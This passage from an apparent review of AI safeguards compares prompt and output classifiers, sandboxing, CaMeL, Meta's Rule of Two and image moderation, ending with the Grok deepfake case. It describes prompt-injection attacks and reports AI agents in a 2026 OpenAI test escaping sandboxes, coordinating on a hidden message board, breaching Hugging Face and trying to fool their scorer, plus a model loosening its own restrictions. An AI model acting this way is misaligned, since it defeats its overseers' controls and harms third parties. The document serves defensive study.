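To test how much the answer adds, Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts paired with answers. They tested each classifier on 6,998 new exchanges, once with the prompt alone and once with both the prompt and the answer. About 3.6% of the exchanges were harmful.

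Four of the classifiers caught between 59% and 67% of harmful exchanges from the prompt alone, and between 72% and 76% with the answer. Their precision, the share of flagged exchanges that were harmful, rose from just under half to about 60%. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, caught 85% of harmful exchanges from the prompt alone, but its precision was only 7%. With the answer, it caught 88%, and its precision rose to 75%.

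This is the best of the direct comparisons, and it favours checking the answer on both kinds of error. It is still somewhat unfair to request screening, because every classifier was trained on complete exchanges but then had to judge requests without the answers. This probably explains much of Llama Guard's collapse. Mishra and colleagues did not train a classifier on prompts alone.

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested a whole system, with Jev placed in front of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Jev is a model that returns a probability instead of a written answer. They used 720 harmful prompts, 520 from the AdvBench collection and 200 from XSTest, and 250 safe prompts, all from XSTest and worded to look dangerous.

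In the simplest version, Jev scored each prompt and blocked those above a threshold. In the tiered version, it blocked the most suspicious prompts, passed the least suspicious, and reviewed the language model's answers to the rest before the user saw them.

| Set-up | AdvBench prompts answered (of 520) | Unsafe XSTest prompts answered (of 200) | Safe XSTest prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
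| **No filter** | 349 | 178 | 3 |
| **Request check, strict threshold** | 2 | 15 | 27 |
| **Request check, looser threshold** | 4 | 29 | 10 |
| **Tiers without answer review** | 5 | 42 | 4 |
| **Tiers with answer review** | 3 | 37 | 10 |

Adding answer review reduced the number of harmful prompts answered from 47 to 40, with two fewer from AdvBench and five fewer from XSTest. It also raised refusals of safe prompts from 4 to 10, so it blocked almost as many answers to safe prompts as to harmful ones. A request check with a looser threshold did better, with 33 harmful prompts answered and 10 safe prompts refused. Retuning all the thresholds in the tiered version reduced the number of harmful prompts answered to 28, but the advantage disappeared on prompts held back from the tuning.

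Two features of the design worked against answer review. Jev received only the answer, without the question, so the study tested the weaker kind of output check. It also counted every answered harmful prompt as a failure, even if the answer was harmless. One unsafe prompt was a question about where to find people to shoot, and Jev gave the answer a 1% probability of being harmful. If the answer was harmless, an output check should pass it. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that 6 were safe. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewing an isolated answer can add little, but it does not test an exchange classifier.

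In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States suspended its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave weight-loss advice to people seeking help with eating disorders. In the third comparison, *Preventing Another Tessa*, Reddy and Reddy (2025) tested safeguards for a similar health assistant on 50 harmful and 50 safe prompts, all written by an AI model. The unprotected assistant blocked 2 of the harmful prompts. With strict instructions it blocked 11, and a keyword filter blocked 26.

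A language model that judged the assistant's draft answers blocked all 50. When the same model judged the prompts instead, it blocked 47 according to the paper's text and 50 according to its table. Reddy and Reddy attribute the three misses to harm that appeared in the answer and not in the question, which would fit the case for output checks. But a difference of three in 50 could easily be chance, and the table shows no difference. Reddy and Reddy also do not report how many safe prompts each check blocked, which matters because a check that blocked everything would also score 50 out of 50.

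### Delay and discarded work

Checking an answer takes time, and every blocked answer wastes the computation that went into it. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay for an average answer of 160 tokens, checked in 16 pieces at 36 milliseconds each. If the main model stops for each check, the checks add 576 milliseconds. If it keeps writing during the checks, they add 36 milliseconds at ordinary speeds and about 100 at the fastest speed tested. Delays this short require a quick classifier. The reasoning guard in Na's comparison took about ten seconds per check, compared with 68 milliseconds for ResponseGuard.

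Early stopping also limits the waste. SentGuard needed to read between 5% and 27% of a harmful answer before flagging it, depending on the test set. Mishra and colleagues similarly found that classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full performance after reading 30% of an answer, although they did not run a system that stopped answers. Even without early stopping, the waste would be small on ordinary traffic. If one answer in a thousand is harmful and answers are of similar length, discarding the harmful ones wastes about 0.1% of the computation. Checking the other 999 uses more, which is why probes and two-stage designs matter so much.

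Some harmful text may still reach the user before the system stops. Mishra and colleagues suggest holding back the opening of each answer until the first check and continuing to check requests for the most severe categories.

### Harmless pieces and harmful uses

A person can ask for a dangerous procedure one harmless step at a time, and a check that examines each answer alone will pass every step. Reddy and Reddy list this among Tessa's failings, since its moderation worked turn by turn and warning signs did not add up over a conversation. An exchange classifier that processes the whole conversation can connect the steps, but not if someone spreads the questions over several conversations or accounts. The operator would then have to keep and compare records, which would reduce users' privacy. None of the three direct comparisons tested this problem, as all of them used single questions.

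Output checks are weakest when the same answer could help one user and enable another to do harm. OpenAI's safe-completions policy is designed to judge the answer, but it still considers the request in some cases. If a user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should refuse even information that the policy otherwise allows. Uppaal and colleagues base their test on the premise that the right amount of help depends on the user's purpose.

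A policy based on the answer has to give the same answer to everyone who doesn't state a purpose. GPT-5 answered the fireworks question with a list of standards and advice to ask the manufacturer. This withheld the specifications from a possible bomb-maker, but a licensed display operator would have received the same reply.

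## The case for limiting and undoing the consequence

In the fireworks example, the display operator and the bomb-maker differ in what they do next. Consequence gating applies to those actions rather than to the words that led to them.

### Harm depends on context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about misuse can't be answered without specifying the setting in which a model operates. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might say that a project deadline is near and that the details are attached, just like emails colleagues send each other every day. The malicious part is the attachment or the web page behind a link, and the model that drafts the email has access to neither. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write any emails.

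They find the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concern ordinary laboratory work. Propagandists can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context themselves.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, using the example of an attacker who divides the work. The attacker uses one request to collect public social media posts, another to pick likely targets and a third to draft a message. Each task is ordinary, and only the attacker's own program connects them. An operator could try to supply the missing context by giving the model access to the user's personal information. They warn that an attacker could then extract that information.

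They would therefore put the main defences where attacks happen. The defences against phishing are email scanners, browser warnings, lists of dangerous web addresses and staff training, all of which companies already use against human fraudsters. For biological weapons, they would screen purchases of materials. Such defences also work when no company supervises the model. Anyone can download an open model and run it without a guard model or an output classifier, but a phishing email it writes still has to get past the recipient's spam filter.

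The argument is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They also exempt sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first listed intimate images made without consent as an exception too, but withdrew it because a model cannot detect whether the person consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to refuse to make any nude pictures, since this inconveniences harmless users far less than refusing to write any emails would.

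*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the 2024 essay, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket rules in either direction are unhelpful. The two sides disagree mainly about which defence should come first. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to refuse hinders casual attackers. They also acknowledge that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society, such as everyone now having to question whether a realistic video is authentic. Neither essay measures how well the competing defences work.

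Engineers in older fields already judge a system's safety by where and how it will be used. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note that safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas work on large language models usually considers the model apart from any specific use. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* illustrates the engineering view with a system built to output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however capable the model inside it is.

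### Limits that do not depend on a guess

Security engineers have another reason to prefer limits of this kind, because attackers can try repeatedly. A classifier with 99% recall stops 99 attacks in 100, but if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. A real attacker would also learn from the failures. A rule that blocks a program from opening network connections works as well on the hundredth attempt as on the first, unless the software enforcing it has a flaw.

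A limit can prevent an effect, cap its size or make it reversible. Let *p* be the probability that a session has an unwanted effect, *s* the size of the loss and *v* the share of the loss that someone can later restore. Then

expected loss per session = *p* × *s* × (1 − *v*)

An agent with a 1% chance per session of destroying 200 hours of work destroys an average of two hours of work per session. A backup that restores 95% of the work cuts the average loss to six minutes. Making the accident 20 times rarer would reduce the loss by the same amount, but is usually much harder.

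| | Prevent the effect | Cap its size | Reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overwritten file** | Give the agent read-only access | Let it write in one folder only | Restore an earlier version, without any later changes |
| **Leaked access key** | Keep the key outside the agent's sandbox | Use a key that expires soon and opens only one service | Cancel the key, although the thief keeps any data already copied |
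| **Published intimate image** | Block the picture before anyone can post it | Take down copies and block new uploads | Impossible for people who have seen or saved it |

Consequence gating works best for harms like an overwritten file, because the agent can work freely while the file's owner repairs the occasional mistake. Protection against the intimate image depends almost entirely on recognising the picture or the request in time to prevent the harm, so the operator still needs the classifiers that a hard limit was supposed to replace.

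The most common objection to consequence gating is that some effects cannot be undone. For the worst effects, this objection is decisive. Nobody can reverse the release of a pathogen, and the loss could be enormous, so an imperfect check on requests and answers can be justified even if it makes a release only slightly less likely. The objection is much weaker for the many smaller mistakes that agents make with files and settings.

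### Sandboxes and least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires, and a sandbox enforces it. The model writes a tool call, and separate software runs it inside the sandbox, which is often a virtual computer in the cloud. When the program tries to open a file or contact a network address, the operating system checks the attempt against a list of what is permitted and blocks anything else. The check doesn't depend on the model's reasons, so persuading the model doesn't give an attacker access to anything outside the list.

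*Inside the lethal trifecta*, by the security company Sophos, describes a tool called nono that locks the list when the agent starts. Nono also keeps passwords and access keys out of the agent program's memory, where injected instructions might otherwise reach them.

A sandbox cannot distinguish good from bad uses of the actions it permits. As Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, if an agent is allowed to send email, an attacker can trick it into sending confidential data, and the sandbox will let the message through. To stop the leak without blocking all email, the system has to track where each piece of data came from and where it may go.

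### Tracking data from source to destination

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design from Google DeepMind, does this tracking with two language models and an ordinary program between them. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a colleague, Dana, the total of an invoice that arrived this morning.

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but not the invoice. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python: find the invoice, extract the total, and email it to Dana's address in the contact list.
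2. The ordinary program carries out the plan. It fetches the invoice and passes it to a "quarantined" model, which must return its answer in a fixed format, in this case a number.
3. The program labels the number with its source and with any restrictions on its use.
4. Before the email goes out, the program checks the labels on the address and the text against a rule for the email tool.

The invoice might also contain a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. This may fool the quarantined model, but the model can return only a number, and the plan has no step that forwards anything. The attacker could still make the number wrong, so CaMeL protects the choice of actions better than the accuracy of the data.

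The honest email may fail too, because the total came from an outside email. According to Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, CaMeL by default rejects any tool call whose inputs derive from untrusted data. They report that it completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo under this policy. Some of the remaining third would have failed without any protection, but Tallam and Miller attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted data as equally risky. A limit therefore has false positives too, because it prevents some harmless tasks. Some tasks are also hard to plan in advance. If a user tells the agent to do whatever the manager's latest email asks, the right plan depends on text that the privileged model must not read.

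Tallam and Miller propose stricter rules for actions with more serious possible consequences. The agent could list calendar events after a basic check on the data's source. It would ask for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to move a file to a shared folder. Emails, bank transfers and other irreversible or externally visible actions would still go through the full checks and also need approval with more than one proof of identity. This would probably let the agent finish more tasks, but Tallam and Miller did not test it on AgentDojo.

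They also list several weaknesses in CaMeL:

- **Dishonest users:** CaMeL assumes that the user's own request is harmless, so it offers no protection against a user who means harm.
- **Indirect leaks:** if a plan contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.
- **Delay:** two models mean about twice as many model calls. At the response times of the older GPT-4, processing ten emails could take more than ten seconds. In Tallam and Miller's internal tests, reusing stored plans and replacing some model calls with simple programs cut the delay by up to half.
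- **Upkeep:** every tool needs its own rule, and a large organisation may have hundreds of tools.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a simpler limit, which requires no labels on individual pieces of data. It starts from the view that prompt injection is "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Until models can reliably detect such attacks, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

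- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker can steal a user's emails through prompt injection only if a malicious message reaches the agent, the agent has access to the emails, and the agent can send them to the attacker. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. An email assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work without any private data, or send messages to untrusted recipients only after a person has approved the draft.

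Meta's other examples show what an agent loses under each choice. A travel assistant that searches the web and has access to its user's private details must ask before booking or paying for anything. A research assistant that browses freely runs in a sandbox without the user's logins. A coding agent that can change a company's live systems may read only material from approved authors. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

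Meta claims that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of security risks. It reports no test of this, and the claim depends on how reliably the third property is removed. If the agent reads only messages from trusted senders, an attacker may take over one of their accounts. If a person has to approve each draft, safety again depends on someone's judgement, and Meta warns that users may confirm without reading. The rule also does not cover an agent's own mistakes, so a coding agent that reads only approved material can still delete the wrong database.

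### Staging, dry runs and rollback

An agent's mistake does less damage if its effects are checked before they become final. In a dry run, a tool lists what a command would do without doing it. For the developer who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", a dry run would list every branch the command would delete, including those on the shared server. With staging, the agent changes a copy, and a person or a program compares it with the original before the copy replaces the original. A rollback undoes a change after it has taken effect.

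In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley proposed GoEX, an early attempt to build such measures into the software that runs an agent's actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge a result they can see than to predict what a proposed action will do. GoEX therefore combined an undo function with limits on the damage an action could cause if it could not be undone.

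Rollback can restore only what the system has saved. With hourly snapshots, undoing one bad change can also erase up to an hour of good changes, including other people's. The agent must also be unable to delete the snapshots, or it may delete them along with the data in a mistaken clean-up.

Many actions outside the computer cannot be undone by restoring an earlier state. A company can refund a wrong payment, but it cannot make a recipient forget an email. It can, however, hold each outgoing email for a minute so that the user can cancel it. This delays every email and helps only if the user notices the mistake within that minute.

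### Late detection and disabled limits

Misuse should be easier to judge accurately after the fact than before it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that an investigator can examine hundreds of queries from one account and can treat an actual attack as evidence of intent. But by then the first victims have clicked the attacker's link, so suspending the account limits the harm instead of preventing it. The same is true when an operator takes down a picture. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that developers had published too little to show how well such monitoring works.

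Limits also fail when people do not use them. Sophos reports that OpenClaw, an AI agent, runs its tool calls in isolated containers only if the user enables this. When limits require confirmation too often, users start approving requests without reading them, and some turn the permission checks off. Agents can also loosen their own limits. OpenAI describes a model that started a second coding session in a less restricted mode when it had no need to.

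Better design can reduce this problem. Tallam and Miller propose asking users to confirm only changes and outside messages, so that they see fewer requests. A sandbox can also reduce interruptions, since an agent needs permission only for steps that would take it outside the sandbox. These remedies make people more likely to leave the limits on, but they do not help if an agent finds a way through those limits.

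### When containment fails

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test measured hacking ability, and OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service that did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents exploited this service to get online and to leave messages for one another.

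METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR cautions that it relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says it marked any cuts that mattered to its conclusions.

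Detection came late. By OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those findings were. They had the package service rebuilt, and the agents were back online by 8 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face's servers followed within days. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. An alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

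Hugging Face, the company under attack, therefore reported the break-in before OpenAI, which was running the agents, understood it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defences belong at the target of an attack, although Hugging Face's defences did not keep the agents out either. OpenAI could cancel credentials and rebuild its own systems, but the damage was only partly reversible because the agents had copied some private data into a public dataset.

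The incident is stronger evidence against relying on containment alone than against containment in general. OpenAI had left out several safeguards it uses with its public models. In a later test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitoring would have worked, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what the investigation had uncovered.

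OpenAI has since tightened its limits. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the end of live internet access in October. Containment is especially important during development because models may not have finished their safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new environment, and they still found ways out of virtual machines, onto the internet and between isolated tasks. The company strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training.

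OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt the output of any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself fails, it also stops the models. But the decision to intervene can take much longer. In the Hugging Face case, about seven weeks passed between the first signs that staff noticed and the order to stop.

OpenAI is trying to shorten that delay too. Its monitors now page staff automatically, and for the most severe alerts it expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the average rate in July, the agents would exchange almost 300 messages and files in that time. Training also halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). This avoids waiting for a human decision, but a model that reaches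 the internet undetected will keep running.

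## Images: what the picture shows that the prompt does not

Image services do most of their checking before the user receives the picture, because afterwards the user can copy it anywhere. OpenAI has measured its request check and its output check on the same pictures, so the two can be compared directly. But it tested its own products, and its own models did much of the grading.

### The path of an image request

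Suppose someone uploads a holiday photo to ChatGPT and asks for a change to it. In Images 2.5, the version that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, the request can pass through six stages:

1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before it reaches the image model.
2. A monitor examines the prompt and the uploaded photo, both separately and together. The monitor is a model that can process text and images, and OpenAI trained it to reason about content policies.
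3. The image model draws the picture. It may turn a harmful request into a harmless picture.
4. The same monitor examines the finished picture and can withhold it.
5. The system attaches a record of the picture's origin and an invisible watermark.
6. OpenAI looks for patterns of misuse, such as repeated attempts to get help with biological weapons, and suspends some accounts.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an earlier version in which the chat model itself made the first refusal. OpenAI acted most strictly against accounts over images of child sexual abuse, banning the account after any confirmed match with a known image.

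Google's service for business customers follows a similar order, with a refusal by the model, a filter on the prompt and a filter on the picture. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the service checks both the prompt and the picture for sexual content, hate, children and celebrities, but checks only the prompt for dangerous content and personal information.

Checking only the prompt can miss dangerous content, because image models can now draw legible diagrams with details that the user never supplied. Before releasing Images 2.0 in April 2026, OpenAI asked it for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make a biological toxin. An expert found a few of them accurate enough to possibly help. OpenAI therefore applies its biological policy to finished pictures as well as to requests. It tested the monitor that checks the pictures on 772 such images and reports that recall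 and precision were comparable to those of its checks on text, but does not publish the figures.

### What each check caught

In OpenAI's adversarial test of Images 2.0, a grading model picked out the pictures that broke the rules. OpenAI then determined separately whether the check on the prompt and the check on the image would have stopped each one. It repeated the test in thinking mode, in which Images 2.0 reasons and can search the web before it draws.

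| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Pictures generated** | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| **Pictures that broke the rules** | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| **Caught by the image check** | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| **Caught by the prompt check** | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| **Caught by at least one check** | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| **Missed by both** | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| **Safe outcomes, as a share of all pictures** | 99.1% | 99.2% |

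The image check's catch rate was 10 percentage points higher than the prompt check's in standard mode and 29 points higher in thinking mode. But the prompt check caught 60 pictures in standard mode and 49 in thinking mode that the image check missed.

Recall was much lower in thinking mode, yet the share of safe outcomes hardly changed. The chance that a test prompt ends in a harmful picture on the user's screen is

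share shown = share of pictures that break the rules × share of those that both checks miss

In standard mode this is 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.9%. In thinking mode it is 6.7% × 12.5%, or about 0.8%. The checks missed three times the share of bad pictures in thinking mode, but the model drew less than a third as many. OpenAI attributes the smaller number of bad pictures to safe-completions, the training that teaches a model to turn a harmful request into a safe one.

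That explains the steady outcome but not why the checks caught a smaller share of the remaining violations. The most likely reason is selection. Blatantly worded requests are easy for the prompt check to recognise and probably also easy for the thinking model to recognise and defuse, so the remaining violations would come mostly from requests that sound innocent. This fits the table, where the prompt check lost far more recall than the image check. The thinking model may also add harmful details that are not in the prompt while researching a picture, and the prompt check could not have caught those. OpenAI did not test either explanation.

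The repeated runs add some uncertainty. Thinking mode produced so few violations the first time that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more. If a few prompts produced a violation on every run, they would make up a large share of the 464.

OpenAI gives no false positive rate for this test, and its published figures do not show how many of the 2,427 pictures that followed the rules in standard mode would have been blocked by the checks. Each of these pictures counts as a safe outcome whether or not it would have been blocked, so the 99.1% does not measure how often the checks would deny users pictures that the rules allow.

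### Sexual and political requests

For Images 2.5, OpenAI sorted the outcomes of adversarial prompts by subject. Each prompt led to a harmless picture, a block, or a harmful picture that the user would have seen. The table covers Sunburst, one of the two models in the release.

| Subject | Harmless picture | Blocked | Harmful picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sexual** | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
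| **Abuse** | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| **Other, including religious figures and compromising pictures of real people** | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| **Self-harm** | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| **Violence and gore** | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| **Extremism** | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| **Wrongdoing** | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| **Hate** | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| **Political** | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
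| **All prompts** | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

Preventing harmful images from sexual prompts depends almost entirely on the checks around the model, which blocked nearly nine in ten of these prompts. The checks matter little for political prompts, because nine in ten ended in a harmless picture. A political request probably leaves more to draw once the objectionable part is removed. If someone asks for a poster with a false voting date, the model can draw the poster without the date, but a request for pornography leaves nothing harmless to draw.

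The grading could also explain part of the difference. If a fake photograph shows a politician shaking hands with a criminal, a grader that sees only an ordinary handshake may count it as harmless.

OpenAI's figures combine blocks on the prompt with blocks on the picture, so they do not show which check stopped the sexual requests. Some of the rates also depend on few cases. The percentages imply about 193 sexual prompts, with one harmful picture shown by Sunburst and four by Images 2.0. The zero rate for extremism comes from only about 39 prompts. OpenAI found no statistically significant improvement from Images 2.0 to Sunburst in the share of harmful pictures shown, overall or for any subject.

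Images 2.0, the baseline, let through 1.64% in this test, almost twice its rate in April. The prompts or the grading probably differed, so a change from one OpenAI system card to the next is weak evidence that a product got safer or more dangerous.

### How often the checks block permitted pictures

Neither of the 2026 tests measured over-refusal. OpenAI last published over-refusal figures for an image model in March 2025. They covered the first image generator built into GPT-4o and came from three sets of prompts. Outside testers wrote the first by hand and a model generated the second, both to probe the limits of the policy. The third imitated real use. OpenAI ran each set with only the checks on prompts and pictures, then again with the chat model also free to refuse.

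| Test set | Rule-breaking results, checks only | With chat refusals | Permitted requests refused, checks only | With chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human testers** | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| **Generated by a model** | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| **Realistic scenarios** | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Chat refusals made the system somewhat safer in every set but also blocked more permitted requests. Results differed more from one set to another. With the checks alone, the system wrongly refused one in ten permitted requests from the model-generated set but only one in 250 from the realistic set, probably because fewer of the realistic requests were borderline.

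Violent, abusive and hateful imagery was the hardest subject. On the human testers' prompts, chat refusals reduced rule-breaking results from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised wrong refusals from 8.3% to 20.5%. OpenAI's policy generally allowed violence in art and fiction and allowed hateful symbols in an educational setting, so the system had to judge the purpose of a picture as well as its contents.

The check on uploads had its own false positives. At first, OpenAI did not let users edit realistic photos of children, and it used a classifier to decide which uploads showed a child. On nearly 4,000 test images, the classifier recognised 97% of the photos of children but labelled only 78% of the photos of adults correctly. A fifth of the images it labelled as photos of children showed something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit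 pictures of themselves. That seems reasonable for a rule that protects children from abuse, since those adults lose only a convenience.

For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports both kinds of error for the output check alone. OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model trained only to be helpful, so that it would not refuse. It then tested whether the production checks, which scanned video frames, captions and audio transcripts, blocked the right videos.

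| Subject | Harmful videos blocked | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Sexual content, no real person's likeness** | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| **Sexual content, real person's likeness** | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| **Self-harm** | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| **Violence and gore** | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| **Political persuasion** | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| **Extremism and hate** | 96.8% | 0.9% |

These recall rates are high for a single check. The self-harm check misses almost no harmful videos, but if one video in a thousand broke the self-harm rule, fewer than 2% of the videos it blocked would be harmful. Ordinary harmless videos would probably trigger the check less often than the harmless videos in a test built from adversarial prompts.

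### Marks on the finished picture

Once the user has the picture, the operator can still help others find out where it came from. OpenAI adds metadata to the file alongside the picture, using C2PA, a standard that software companies and publishers developed together. Metadata can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or a website converts the file, so OpenAI also puts an invisible watermark in the picture itself. Since September 2026 it has used SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind.

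A mark works only if the generator adds it, the file keeps it, and the platform where the picture appears detects it and labels the picture. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested this in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five large platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the most, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators.

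In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Whether a label appeared depended on the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload.

Some of these failures began with the generator. Meta did not seem to add C2PA metadata to pictures from its own AI website, although it helps run the group behind the standard. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, a summary by a news-industry standards body, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Labelling can therefore work when every company involved does its part. But Indicator posted the files as an honest user would, and someone who wants to deceive can remove the metadata or choose a generator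 that adds no mark.

Since August 2026, laws in California and the European Union have required many generators to offer the public a way to detect their output. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found that seven of 13 large providers seemed to have no such tool. Only one of the other six providers had a tool that recognised every test image from its own company. The EU's remaining grace period ended on 2 December 2026, so generators that were already on the market before August must now also mark their output in machine-readable form (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

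Without a mark, people have to infer a picture's origin from the pixels. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) found that detectors were better at recognising real images than fakes, and that most missed AI edits to real photos. That weakness matters most when the altered photo shows an actual person. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, ran 15 authentic war photos through five detectors. Two made no mistakes, but another labelled six of the photos as AI-generated, so a newsroom that relied on it would have rejected real evidence.

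### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos. They could ask in a public reply to someone's post, and Grok then posted the picture publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

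The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used a broader definition that included men, children and anyone in swimwear. From a random sample of 20,000 images, it estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that showed children. The figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the researchers did not look at the prompts. Their total therefore includes pictures of invented people as well as altered photos of real ones.

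These pictures would not have been hard to catch. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, plain requests worked, so users didn't need to get round any safeguard. The New York Times reporters found the sexualised images afterwards with two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content. X could have run similar models before publishing. It also knew whose post each photo came from, which neither the prompt nor the picture reveals. In AI Forensics' sample, 95% of the messages to Grok were replies to other people's posts.

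Around 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users, and about a week later it said that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. In AI Forensics' first sample, from the turn of the year, 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%.

It is hard to say what caused this large fall. AI Forensics measured it at about the time X announced the second restriction, so that restriction may not have been the cause. The first restriction had also changed who was requesting images, since paying users went from 22% of requests to nearly all of them. AI Forensics concludes only that X had put some safeguards in place.

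The safeguards on X did not cover Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations there on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Some of the people depicted appeared to be minors. Conger and colleagues found that even on X, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that *WIRED* journalists later found dozens of sexualised fakes of famous women on Grok's website, some of them photorealistic. A check protects people only in the products where the operator runs it, so a user refused on X could switch to Grok's website or app.

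### Takedown and the EU ban

The main legal remedy for pictures that are already public is takedown. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms are generally not liable for what their users post, but they must promptly remove illegal material once someone reports it. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, when the person depicted asks.

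Takedown was slow and incomplete in the Grok case. On 15 January, at least six days after Grok had posted them, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X. Engadget adds that some images remained available at their own web addresses after the posts were deleted. X says it also uses hash matching to block further copies, but a generator can make a new picture from the same photo in seconds, and the new picture's hash will not match.

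In response, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

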